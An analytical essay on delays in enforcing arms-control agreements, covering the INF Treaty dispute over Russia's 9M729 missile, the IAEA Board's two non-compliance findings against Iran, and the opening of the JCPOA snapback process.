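The United States waited until October 2016 to call a session of the Commission. Delegations met in Geneva on 15 and 16 November, joined by Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had become parties when the Soviet Union broke up. The session took about a month to arrange but came 42 months after the first private complaint, so the Commission's rules can explain very little of the delay.

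Analysts had disagreed about whether a session would help. Some hoped that the two governments would talk more frankly there than in public, and perhaps review the data from suspicious tests together. Others doubted that Russia would take part if it first had to acknowledge the tests. Russia did attend, but it conceded nothing.

The Commission held a second session from 12 to 14 December 2017, two weeks after Ford had named the missile. The participants agreed that the treaty was important, and Russia reportedly denied that the missile had ever flown a banned distance. The Commission never met again, having spent five days in total on the dispute. The two governments also discussed the missile elsewhere, and Thompson counted more than 30 American engagements with Russian officials by May 2019.

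Russia deployed the missile between the two sessions. In October 2016, American officials told the New York Times that Russia was producing more missiles than it needed for testing. In December, a month after the Geneva session, one unit was at the Kapustin Yar test site and another moved to a base elsewhere in Russia. The newspaper reported the deployment in February 2017, and General Paul Selva, vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed it in March.

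Gottemoeller had argued in December 2015 that diplomacy was restraining Russia. She said Russia had not yet deployed the missile because deployment would have confirmed to the world that it was cheating. If she was right, the restraint lasted about another year. In March 2017, Jon Wolfsthal, by then out of government, told the U.S. House of Representatives that deployment was a more substantial violation than testing, and that no "magic bullet" would bring Russia back into compliance.

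### Russia's defence and its counter-charges

Russia's fullest defence of the missile came in November 2018, when Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov called the American charge a fabrication. He said that the 9M729 was an upgraded missile for the Iskander-M system, and that it had flown less than 480 kilometres when Russia fired it to its maximum range at Kapustin Yar on 18 September 2017. The treaty defined range as the distance a missile could fly on a full load of fuel, so the test could support his denial only if the missile had used all the fuel it could carry.

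At talks in Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russia reportedly offered to display the missile and demonstrate that it could not reach a banned range if the United States showed that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. Thompson, who led the American delegation, replied that looking at a missile would not reveal how far it could fly. A month earlier, she had told reporters that Russia could comply by altering the missile to shorten its range (Huntsman and Thompson, 2018, *Briefing on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF)*). But in Geneva the United States would accept only the destruction of the missiles, their launchers and the supporting equipment.

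Eight days later, Russia's defence ministry showed foreign military attachés and journalists a launcher and a missile container at an exhibition centre near Moscow. Officials said that the 9M729 was slightly longer than the permitted 9M728 because it had a bigger warhead and guidance system, and that its range was no greater. The United States and most of its allies did not attend. Topychkanov and Davis write in *Russian–United States nuclear arms control and disarmament*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that it is unclear whether the container held a 9M729.

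Russia also accused the United States of three violations. It had complained about at least one of them for years before the American finding in 2014, so it did not invent all three in response.

The oldest complaint was about the rockets that the United States used as targets in missile defence tests. Some contained motors from retired Minuteman II missiles, and one type flew about 1,000 kilometres. The United States replied that the treaty allowed old rocket stages for research, and that the targets had never carried warheads.

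Russia also pointed to armed drones, which arguably fit the treaty's definition of a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays in the air by aerodynamic lift. The United States answered that drones release their weapons and return to be used again, whereas a cruise missile destroys itself.

Russia's most serious charge concerned the Mk-41 launcher at an American missile-defence site in Romania, which opened in May 2016. NTI's *US-Russia Arms Control in Peril* (2019) dates the charge to 28 July 2014, the same month as the American finding. On ships, the Mk-41 can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles as well as defensive interceptors. Russia argued that if the launchers in Romania could do the same, the treaty banned them as launchers for intermediate-range missiles.

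American officials said that the Mk-41 launchers in Romania lacked the software and other equipment needed to fire Tomahawks. The Congressional Research Service considered the Russian argument "somewhat logical" but inconsistent with the treaty, which counted a launcher only if it had launched a ground-launched missile. Nobody had fired a Tomahawk from an Mk-41 on land. But the treaty did not require launchers that could fire Tomahawks to look different from those that could not, so Russia could not easily check the American claim. The service suggested that the United States might offer further reassurance for political reasons.

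The US Army later used a variant of the Mk-41 in Typhon, a ground-based missile system that can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles (Liang 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). The Army introduced Typhon after the treaty had ended. Typhon shows that Russia's concern about the technology was reasonable, though not that the launchers in Romania could fire Tomahawks. An American violation would not, however, have made the 9M729 legal.

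### Sixty days, then six months

The United States responded slowly, partly because it valued the treaty and saw little immediate danger. Obama's officials repeatedly said they wanted Russia to comply and the treaty to survive. In early 2017 President Trump's defence secretary, James Mattis, said the violation threatened American forces and allies but would not give Russia a "significant military advantage".

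The Trump administration reviewed its options for most of 2017. On 8 December it announced that it would continue diplomacy, impose economic penalties on companies that had helped make the 9M729, and start research on an American ground-launched missile. The treaty allowed such research, but not testing or production. The administration promised to stop the penalties and the research if Russia complied.

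On 20 October 2018 Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. He cited Russia's violation and the buildup of intermediate-range missiles by China, which had never joined the treaty. Russia could have done nothing about China's missiles, so destroying the 9M729 might not have kept the United States in the treaty.

The announcement seems to have surprised the NATO allies. At a meeting in Brussels on 4 December, allies led by Germany pressed Secretary of State Mike Pompeo to give diplomacy a last chance, according to Reuters' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty* (2018). Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and said the United States would suspend its own obligations in 60 days unless Russia complied. In return, the allies backed the American finding.

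Jon Huntsman, the American ambassador in Moscow, objected to the word "ultimatum" because the United States had been raising the problem for five years. He also said that the country had never set a deadline before. By then, 53 months had passed since the public finding.

The deadline led to the Geneva meeting and the exhibition near Moscow, but Russia did not change its position. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave the six months' notice that the treaty required for withdrawal. President Vladimir Putin announced a Russian suspension the same day and signed the decree on 4 March. American and Russian officials met several more times that spring and summer, in Vienna, Sochi, Prague and Geneva, without result. The treaty ended on 2 August.

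| Date | Event | Months from private accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Russia begins developing the missile | Roughly 8 years before |
| 2008 | Flight tests begin | About 5 years before |
| Late 2011 | Obama administration tells Congress | About 18 before |
| May 2013 | United States complains to Russia in private | 0 |
| July 2014 | United States publishes its finding | 14 |
| November 2016 | Special Verification Commission meets | 42 |
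| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile | 43 |
| November 2017 | United States names the missile | 54 |
| December 2017 | Commission meets for the last time | 55 |
| October 2018 | Trump announces withdrawal | 65 |
| December 2018 | United States sets the 60-day deadline | 67 |
| February 2019 | United States gives notice | 69 |
| August 2019 | Treaty ends | 75 |

The treaty ended about 61 months after the public finding. The 60-day deadline and the six-month notice period took up the last 241 days, or about eight months. The treaty required only the six months' notice, and the 60 days were a concession to the allies.

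If the United States had given notice of withdrawal when it published its finding in July 2014, the treaty would have ended in January 2015, nearly two years before Russia deployed the missile. Russia could then have deployed it legally. The United States would have been free to build its own missile, but it had none ready. Thompson told the Senate in May 2019 that the country still could not field one immediately.

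The United States announced its research in December 2017, 41 months after finding Russia in violation. It could have begun this work at any time after the finding and stayed within the treaty, so starting research earlier would have had fewer drawbacks than withdrawing earlier. The research probably saved time later. The United States test-fired a ground-launched cruise missile on 18 August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, and a ballistic missile that December.

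### Why Russia kept the missile

Russia had wanted to leave the treaty before the dispute began. Senior Russian officials suggested as early as 2004 that both countries should withdraw, according to Thompson. In 2007 Defence Minister Sergei Ivanov told his American counterpart, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted intermediate-range missiles to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. That year Russia also proposed, with American support, opening the treaty to every country that had such missiles, but no other country joined.

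Russia could have withdrawn at six months' notice, as the United States later did. By staying in and building the missile secretly, it kept the United States bound by limits that Russia itself was breaking. Coats believed that this was the purpose. If he was right, delay itself benefited Russia, and the American threat to end the treaty was weak, because Russia would lose the limits on American missiles but would also be freed from the limits on its own.

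By early 2019, the United States had told its allies that Russia had four battalions armed with the 9M729. The dispute ended without a remedy, and the missile became legal when the treaty ended.

### The missile and the moratorium since 2019

When the treaty ended, Russia promised not to deploy ground-launched missiles of the formerly banned ranges in any region where the United States had not deployed similar ones. Putin invited NATO countries to make the same promise. NATO replied that the offer was not credible because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. France, however, thought it might be a basis for talks.

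In October 2020 Putin also offered mutual inspections. The Americans could check that Russia had no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and the Russians could examine the missile-defence launchers in Romania and Poland. In December 2021 and January 2022 the two governments exchanged proposals on new limits, and the United States said it was willing to discuss such transparency measures. The United States broke off the talks when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

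Russia ended its moratorium on 4 August 2025. According to TASS's *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium*, the foreign ministry said the conditions for it had disappeared and Western missile deployments directly threatened Russia. The ministry cited Typhon's deployment to the Philippines for exercises in 2024 and its use in Australia in July 2025.

Seventeen days later, Russia began firing 9M729s at Ukraine, according to a senior Ukrainian official quoted in Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). The official counted 23 launches by the end of October 2025, and two earlier launches in 2022. Dawn reported that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, referred journalists' questions about the report to the defence ministry.

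These attacks have produced the best public evidence about the missile's range. On 5 October 2025 a Russian strike killed four people in the village of Lapaiivka, more than 600 kilometres from Russian territory. Reuters examined pictures of the debris, and two fragments were marked 9M729. Jeffrey Lewis, a missile expert at Middlebury College, found that the parts matched what he expected of the missile. A military source told Reuters that a 9M729 fired that day had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. The Jerusalem Post later published a Reuters report on more fragments from four regions of western Ukraine. Analysts at Janes, a defence intelligence company, judged these fragments highly likely to come from the 9M729.

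A flight of 1,200 kilometres is two and a half times the maximum range that Ryabkov gave in 2018. Russia could have improved the missile since then, so the debris does not prove that the missile could fly that far while the treaty was in force. But the evidence, which came 11 years after the public finding, fits the American account much better than the Russian one.

Russia was still using the missile in May 2026, when it fired one at Kyiv in a large attack, according to UNN's *Russia struck Kyiv on May 24 with a rare 9M729 missile*. Ukrainian military intelligence had estimated in December 2025 that Russia had about 50 of the missiles and could make up to 250 a year. In the same attack on Kyiv, Russia launched an Oreshnik, an intermediate-range ballistic missile that the INF Treaty would have banned. It was the third Oreshnik strike of the war, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia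 carries out massive attack on Kyiv region, including Oreshnik missile strike* (2026).

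## Iran's safeguards violations and the IAEA Board, 2002 to 2006 and 2019 to 2025

Iran's nuclear disputes went to an international body, whereas in the Krasnoyarsk and 9M729 disputes the United States both made the accusation and judged whether it was true. As a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Iran has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the IAEA check that it does not divert nuclear material to them. The agency's 35-country Board of Governors has found Iran in non-compliance twice. The first finding came in September 2005, 37 months after an opposition group exposed two undeclared sites, and UN sanctions followed 15 months later. The second came in June 2025, more than six years after inspectors began asking about traces of uranium. The Board then waited another 15 months before reporting Iran to the Security Council.

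### The route to the Security Council

The IAEA's founding Statute of 1957 sets out the procedure. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the agency and passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy it and reports it to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Council can then impose sanctions that every UN member must apply.

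The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes this route as automatic in theory, because the Statute uses the word "shall" for each of the agency's steps. In practice, every step leaves room for judgement. Inspectors and the Director General choose how to describe what they have found. In June 2003, according to Dawn's *IAEA not ready to take Iran to UN*, a diplomat pointed out that the agency's first critical report on Iran avoided the word "violation" and said only that Iran had failed to meet its obligations. The Board can postpone a vote or condemn a state without finding it in non-compliance. Once the Board does find non-compliance, it must report the state but can choose when. The Security Council need not act, and any of its five permanent members can veto sanctions.

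Article III.B.4 of the IAEA Statute provides a second route to the Security Council, by which the agency notifies the Council when its work raises questions within the Council's competence. The Board does not have to find a state in non-compliance first. In 2005 the Board invoked both routes against Iran.

Neither route has a deadline. Under Article XII.C of the Statute, the Director General must transmit the inspectors' reports "thereupon" and the accused state must remedy any non-compliance "forthwith", but the article does not say how quickly the Board must act. The drafters probably did not foresee a dispute like Iran's. They wrote about a decade before the NPT existed, and the article's references to a "recipient State" suggest they were thinking mainly of countries receiving the agency's help with particular projects. Governments have since found the lack of a deadline useful, because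 they can offer to delay a report in return for concessions.

A determined majority on the Board could take a case from the Director General's report to the Security Council in about two weeks. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, an article on the procedure, notes that the last three steps can happen simultaneously, so the Board can make a finding and report it in the same resolution. In June 2025 the Board voted 12 days after receiving the key report. It moved much faster against North Korea in 1993 than it ever has against Iran. The Board rarely finds non-compliance. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases in the agency's history up to 2022.

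### What inspectors learned in 2002 and 2003

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and had a heavy-water project at Arak. The United States publicly confirmed this in December, according to the Arms Control Association. Enrichment increases the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. The same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or bomb material.

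Iran was not breaking safeguards rules by leaving either site undeclared when the group exposed them. The rules then in force required Iran to provide design information on a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material entered it. Iran first fed gas into a centrifuge at Natanz on 25 June 2003, so the information would have been due in late December 2002. Iran did not have to declare the heavy-water plant at all. The exposure mattered because it prompted inspectors to look harder at the rest of the programme, where they found violations.

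The first follow-up was slow. In September 2002 Director General Mohamed ElBaradei asked Gholamreza Aghazadeh, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, about the two sites, and Aghazadeh agreed to a visit. It was scheduled for October but took place on 21 and 22 February 2003. During the visit Iran acknowledged that it had imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium in 1991 without telling the agency. Inspectors had already been pursuing the shipment, and the supplier had recently confirmed it after repeated enquiries. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the critical report of 6 June, listed the import among several failures by Iran to meet its obligations.

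Iran changed its account as inspectors tested it. It first said it had developed its centrifuges without using uranium in them. In March 2003 inspectors noticed that a cylinder of imported uranium gas was lighter than it should have been, and Iran blamed leaking valves for the missing 1.9 kilograms. The inspectors also wanted to take samples at a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran, where Iran admitted making centrifuge parts. Iran initially refused, then opened part of the workshop in March and all of it in May, and the inspectors took their samples in August. The samples contained particles of enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. Iran attributed the particles to contamination on imported parts, but in October it admitted using the missing gas to test centrifuges at Kalaye.

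The Board's early requests had mixed results. On 19 June 2003 it encouraged Iran not to put nuclear material into the pilot plant at Natanz, but Iran put material in six days later. On 12 September the Board called on Iran to suspend enrichment and gave it until the end of October to remedy its safeguards failures and cooperate fully. Iran responded in October by promising to disclose its whole programme.

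The IAEA followed its June and August reports with a third on 10 November 2003. By then Iran had acknowledged an 18-year centrifuge programme and a 12-year laser enrichment programme. It had also admitted producing small amounts of enriched uranium and separating a little plutonium. The agency described a "policy of concealment" that had lasted until the previous month, but it had no evidence so far that the undeclared work was part of a weapons programme.

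The start of the violation is hard to date. The 18 years would put the start of the centrifuge programme in about 1985, but Iran could legally make centrifuge parts without declaring them. Unreported experiments with nuclear material are a better marker, and these began in 1981. The date of detection is also unclear. The agency learned of two of the laboratories in 1993, and in 1998, after lengthy discussions, Iran reported some of the experiments done there. Inspectors therefore knew about a small part of the undeclared work four years before the opposition group's disclosure.

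### Why the Board held back

By November 2003, the IAEA Board had the evidence to find Iran in non-compliance, but it did not do so until September 2005. Its resolution, reproduced in full in the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on Iran's 'non compliance' with NPT safeguards, September 24, 2005* (2005), relied on the breaches "as detailed in" the November 2003 report, so the Board did not spend the intervening 22 months establishing the facts behind its finding.

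On 26 November 2003, the IAEA Board adopted a resolution that "strongly deplores" Iran's breaches but contains no finding of non-compliance. The Board said it would meet immediately to consider "all options" if further serious failures came to light.

Iran had just given the Board a reason to delay a finding of non-compliance. On 21 October 2003, in Tehran, Iran promised the foreign ministers of France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) that it would suspend enrichment and reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel. The suspension took effect on 10 November. Iran also agreed to sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and did so in December. A finding would have obliged the Board to report Iran to the Security Council. By withholding it, the governments on the Board could still use the threat of a report to hold Iran to the suspension.

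Britain's foreign secretary, Jack Straw, defended this approach in 2005, when the Foreign and Commonwealth Office published a collection of papers on Iran. He argued that a negotiated settlement gives stronger guarantees of future behaviour than an imposed one and is more likely to build trust. Russia and China had different reasons for waiting. Both feared that a referral would turn the standoff into an international crisis, and China also needed Iranian energy, according to Dawn's *IAEA refers Iran to Security Council*.

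A basic disagreement over enrichment weakened the negotiations. Iran regarded the suspension as temporary and insisted on its right to peaceful nuclear energy, while the E3 wanted "objective guarantees" against military use and urged Iran to give up enrichment altogether, as Langenbach explains in a brief for NTI. In November 2004, Iran notified the agency of a renewed suspension under what became known as the Paris Agreement, but the agreement did not settle what would happen after the suspension. The Board adopted four resolutions on Iran in 2004 but did not make a finding of non-compliance in any of them.

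### From the finding to the first sanctions

The arrangement broke down over a plant at Esfahan that converts uranium ore concentrate into the gas fed into centrifuges. On 11 August 2005 the Board called on Iran to restore the full suspension, including at this plant. Iran did not, and on 24 September the Board found it in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. According to leaked accounts of the vote, Russia and China abstained and Venezuela voted against.

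The Board voted against Iran because Iran had ended its suspension by restarting the plant, but the legal basis for the vote was Iran's reporting failures in earlier years. Restarting the plant did not break the safeguards agreement, since Iran had described the suspension as voluntary and the Board itself had called it "non legally binding". The Board relied on the reporting failures although ElBaradei had told it three weeks earlier that Iran was making good progress in correcting them.

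The Board also left open when it would report to the Security Council. ElBaradei told reporters that the international community had sent Iran a message (IAEA, *Transcript of the Director General's Press Statement on Iran*, 2005). The United States later said that the Board had deferred the report in September and again in November to give Iran another chance at diplomacy (U.S. government, *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution*, 2006). The finding had become a second warning to Iran, whose foreign ministry dismissed it as the product of pressure by certain powers and pointed to the divided vote.

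The Board voted to report Iran at a special meeting on 4 February 2006, after taking 133 days to decide. Iran had recently accelerated its enrichment work, according to Kerr's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*. ElBaradei sent the file to New York the same day, and the Secretary-General forwarded it to the Council two days later, on 6 February (United Nations, *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General*, 2006).

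The Council also moved in stages. *Iran* (2006), a forecast by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, correctly predicted that the Council would start with pressure and leave room for diplomacy before punishing Iran. In July the Council adopted Resolution 1696, which required Iran to suspend enrichment and cooperate with the agency. Iran did not comply, and in December the Council imposed its first sanctions on the country in Resolution 1737.

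| Date | Event | Months from exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Iran begins unreported experiments | About 21 years before |
| August 2002 | Opposition group exposes Natanz and Arak | 0 |
| February 2003 | ElBaradei visits Natanz | 6 |
| June 2003 | IAEA first reports that Iran failed to meet its obligations | 10 |
| November 2003 | IAEA details the breaches, and Iran suspends enrichment | 15 |
| August 2005 | Board calls on Iran to restore the suspension | 36 |
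| September 2005 | Board finds Iran in non-compliance | 37 |
| February 2006 | Board reports Iran to the Security Council | 42 |
| July 2006 | Council adopts Resolution 1696 | 47 |
| December 2006 | Council imposes sanctions in Resolution 1737 | 52 |

The Board made its finding about 24 years after the first unreported experiments, and the sanctions began about 25 years after them. If the Board had made its finding in November 2003 and the later stages had taken as long as they did, the sanctions would have begun in February 2005, 22 months earlier.

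### Whether the delay bought restraint

The E3's diplomacy kept Iran from enriching uranium for about two years. Iran had stopped feeding gas into its centrifuges when inspectors visited on 31 October 2003, and in September 2005 it was still only threatening to resume enrichment. Iran's earlier plans give some idea of what the suspension prevented. In February 2003 Iran told ElBaradei that it had installed more than 100 of about 1,000 centrifuges at the pilot plant and would finish by the end of the year. A much larger plant next to it, designed for over 50,000 centrifuges, would start receiving them in early 2005. This schedule was probably too optimistic, since by August 2003 Iran was testing only a small group of ten linked machines.

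Iran lost time on its centrifuges in that period, but it made progress towards producing the uranium gas they needed. In November 2003 the Esfahan conversion plant, designed to produce 200 tonnes of the gas a year, was about to begin commissioning its first production line. By August 2005 the Board was asking Iran to stop tests and production there, so Iran had evidently got at least part of the plant working.

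The delay also helped the inspectors, who had wider access under the Additional Protocol while Iran corrected many of its past reports. But after two and a half years of intensive inspections, the agency still could not clarify some important issues or rule out other undeclared work.

The strongest argument for having waited is that referring Iran to the Security Council did not restore the suspension that the threat of referral had obtained. President Bush (2006), in *Statement on the International Atomic Energy Agency Board of Governors Vote*, said he expected the Council to support calls for Iran to return to the Paris Agreement. Iran did not return to it. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) lists four more Council resolutions on Iran by 2010.

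An earlier referral to the Security Council might still have worked. In 2003 Iran had few working centrifuges and had just admitted to years of concealment, so the Council might have had more influence over it then. But the United States and its allies might have struggled to win over Russia and China, which still abstained when the Board voted two years later. On balance, delaying the referral led Iran to restrain its nuclear program, but Iran could end that restraint whenever it chose.

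Questions about Iran's past work remained open for much longer. Iran and the agency agreed in August 2007 on a plan to answer them, and the agency gave its "final assessment" on 2 December 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). That was 160 months after Natanz was exposed, and Iran had already agreed to the JCPOA.

### Uranium traces and the second finding

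In 2019, after the final assessment, the IAEA began questioning Iran about uranium particles that inspectors had detected at places Iran had never declared. The agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, dated 31 May 2025, concerned three of these places: Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. According to an archive's summary, the IAEA judged that all three had been part of an organised, undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

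Western officials suspect the traces could be evidence of a secret weapons programme that Iran ran until 2003, while Iran says its programme is entirely peaceful, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). If the agency is right about the sites, the "full picture" that Iran promised in October 2003 was incomplete, and part of the violation went undiscovered in the first dispute.

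The date chosen as the start of the violation makes a large difference here too. The undeclared programme had ended about two decades before the Board ruled on it. But the Board based its finding on a more recent violation, Iran's failure to cooperate with the inquiry "since 2019". Inspectors could detect this failure as it happened because Iran was not properly answering their questions.

Before making its finding, the Board adopted five resolutions asking Iran to cooperate, which according to the IAEA were in June 2020, June and November 2022, and June and November 2024. The Board called action by Iran "essential and urgent" each time, yet it let two years pass between the first resolution and the second. For part of that time, governments were trying to revive the JCPOA, which probably made them reluctant to confront Iran.

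In November 2024 the Board asked for a comprehensive assessment of the unresolved questions. The agency took six months to deliver it, and the Board found Iran non-compliant on 12 June 2025. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reported that the motion passed with 19 votes. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and 11 countries abstained. In response, Iran announced that it would open a new enrichment site and upgrade the centrifuges at its Fordow plant, according to DW.

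| Date | Event | Months from first Board resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2000s | Iran's undeclared programme ends, by the IAEA's assessment | Almost two decades before |
| First half of 2019 | Inquiry into the undeclared sites begins | 12 to 17 before |
| June 2020 | Board adopts its first resolution on the inquiry | 0 |
| June 2022 | Board adopts its second | 24 |
| November 2022 | Board adopts its third | 29 |
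| June 2024 | Board adopts its fourth | 48 |
| November 2024 | Board adopts its fifth and requests a full assessment | 53 |
| May 2025 | IAEA delivers the assessment | 59 |
| June 2025 | Board finds Iran in non-compliance | 60 |
| September 2026 | Board reports Iran to the Security Council | 75 |

The Board spent as long on five requests for cooperation as it had on the whole first dispute up to Resolution 1737. Meanwhile, Iran's known capabilities grew. By June 2025, it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from the 90% used in weapons. Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, has said that this would be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. The Board had ruled on the old traces, not the stockpile, so a prompt finding would have limited the stockpile only if governments had used that finding to demand wider concessions, as they did in 2005.

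### Fifteen months to report it

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the finding, and the United States joined in. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. The Board still had to report the finding to the Security Council, and doing so required a separate resolution (Reuters, *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

The Board put off reporting Iran at four more meetings, in September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026. In a joint statement, the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the United States and the E3 called the duty to report "mandatory" and said the Board had deferred each time to give Iran time to change course. The Board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The vote came 454 days after the June 2025 finding, more than three times as long as the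 same step had taken in 2005 and 2006. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) makes the delay look much shorter because it dates the finding to June 2026, when the Board adopted a resolution recalling its finding of the year before.

This time the Board gained very little by waiting. In 2003 Iran had stopped enriching uranium and opened more sites to inspectors. After June 2025 it allowed occasional visits to undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but kept inspectors out of the bombed ones. By September 2026 inspectors had not been able to enter any declared nuclear facility since June, or to verify the highly enriched uranium for more than a year. The four governments that had asked for the vote acknowledged that waiting had not improved cooperation.

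Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, blamed the attacks for the lack of inspections, telling the Board that safe access to the damaged sites was "materially impossible". The British representative, Farrey, replied on behalf of the four governments that the agency saw no technical or safety reason to keep its inspectors away (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). The war makes it hard to know what the Board would have achieved by reporting its finding to the UN Security Council earlier, since Iran might have refused access anyway.

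Any report was also likely to have less effect than in 2006. The Council's earlier sanctions had already returned in September 2025 through snapback, and Russia and China could veto new ones. Eight days after the Board's vote, they vetoed a resolution to keep a panel of experts monitoring the existing sanctions, as Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reported. At a Council meeting on 27 October, Grossi asked Iran to let his inspectors in immediately, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

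## The Iran nuclear deal's snapback, 2020 to 2025

On 28 September 2025 the sanctions that the UN Security Council had imposed on Iran between 2006 and 2010 came back into force. Russia and China opposed their return but could not veto it. The E3 had started the snapback process 30 days earlier, but they had first complained about Iran under the JCPOA on 14 January 2020. The agreement's timetable allowed 65 days from such a complaint to the return of sanctions, but the sanctions returned after 2,084 days, about 32 times as long.

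### How snapback got round the veto

American and European negotiators thought Russia and China might obstruct new Security Council sanctions if Iran broke the JCPOA. The negotiators therefore designed a procedure that would restore the old sanctions automatically, according to *The JCPOA Dispute Mechanism* (Curtis and Lincy, 2020).

The snapback reversed the question on which the Council would vote. Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, a participant in the JCPOA could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance" by another. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not, the sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could therefore veto that resolution, and no other member could use a veto to stop them from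 returning.

If no country submitted a draft resolution within ten days, the Council's president had to submit one. This guaranteed Iran's supporters a vote, although the sanctions would have returned even without one. Only the complaining government could stop the process alone, by telling the Council within the 30 days that the problem had been resolved.

Russia and China accepted these terms in July 2015, when the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2231 (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015). Iran accepted them too, but stated in the text that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments.

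The power to restore the sanctions would end on 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 was to expire, ten years after the JCPOA's "Adoption Day". If a participant used the power before then, the restored sanctions would have no expiry date.

### The written timetable

The JCPOA set out several steps before a complaint could reach the Security Council. A complaint went first to the Joint Commission, made up of senior officials from the participating governments and the European Union's foreign policy chief. Foreign ministers could take it up next. Either side could also ask for a non-binding opinion from a three-member advisory board, with one member chosen by each side and one independent.

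| Stage | Days allowed | Possible extension |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission | 15 | By consensus |
| Foreign ministers, advisory board, or both | 15 | By consensus, for the ministers only |
| Joint Commission considers the board's opinion | 5 | None |
| Security Council | 30 | None |
| Total | 65 | |

The ministers and the board could work at the same time, so their 15 days count only once. The JCPOA calls the first two stages a "30-day process", and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also counts 35 days before the Council stage. In January 2020, the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) wrote that the parties had "some 60 days to negotiate", which may leave out the five days for considering the board's opinion.

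The process could take longer than 65 days, because the participants could extend the first two stages for as long as they all agreed. But a complaining government could refuse to extend them, and nobody could then stop its complaint from reaching the Council. Curtis and Lincy concluded that any one of the E3 could have taken the matter there without the other two.

The procedural minimum may have been only 30 days. Resolution 2231 merely "encourages" governments to use the JCPOA's own steps, and it required only the notification for snapback. The JCPOA was stricter because it called for the complaining government to describe its "good-faith efforts" to exhaust the earlier steps. Iran relied on this difference in 2025.

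### From the American exit to the European complaint

President Trump took the United States out of the JCPOA on 8 May 2018, while Iran was still keeping to it. He restored American sanctions in two phases over the following months but did not use snapback, according to *UN Iran Sanctions at Risk of ‘Snapping Back’* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025).

Iran says it then waited a year for the Europeans to make up for the trade it had lost. They set up a payment channel called INSTEX, but Iran was not satisfied. From mid-2019 it broke the agreement's limits in five announced steps, the last on 5 January 2020, when it declared that it would no longer observe any limit on its number of centrifuges. The British foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, said these steps had left the JCPOA "a shell of an agreement", according to World Nuclear News' *European leaders trigger dispute mechanism of Iran nuclear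 deal*.

Iran announced these breaches itself, so nobody had to discover them. The E3 still spent six months trying to persuade Iran to reverse them. On 6 December 2019 they warned Iran in the Joint Commission that they might use the dispute procedure, according to their statement published by the German Federal Foreign Office. They referred Iran to the Commission on 14 January 2020, nine days after Iran's announcement about the centrifuges.

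Iran replied that it had started the dispute procedure first, citing letters from President Hassan Rouhani to European leaders and ministerial meetings held after the American exit. It also argued that the renewed American sanctions entitled it to stop carrying out its side of the deal. The E3 said Iran had never used the formal channels. Curtis and Lincy thought the text of the JCPOA seemed to support the E3, since it required a party to try the procedure before suspending its commitments. *Comment by the Information and Press Department* (2020), a Russian foreign ministry statement reproduced by Iran Watch, records that Russia had some sympathy for Iran and saw "no reason" for the European complaint.

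### A 15-day stage without an end

The Joint Commission had 15 days to resolve the complaint. After ten days, Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief, announced that the participants agreed they needed more time "due to the complexity of the issues involved", but he gave no new deadline (Borrell, 2020, *Statement by High Representative Josep Borrell following consultations with JCPOA participants*).

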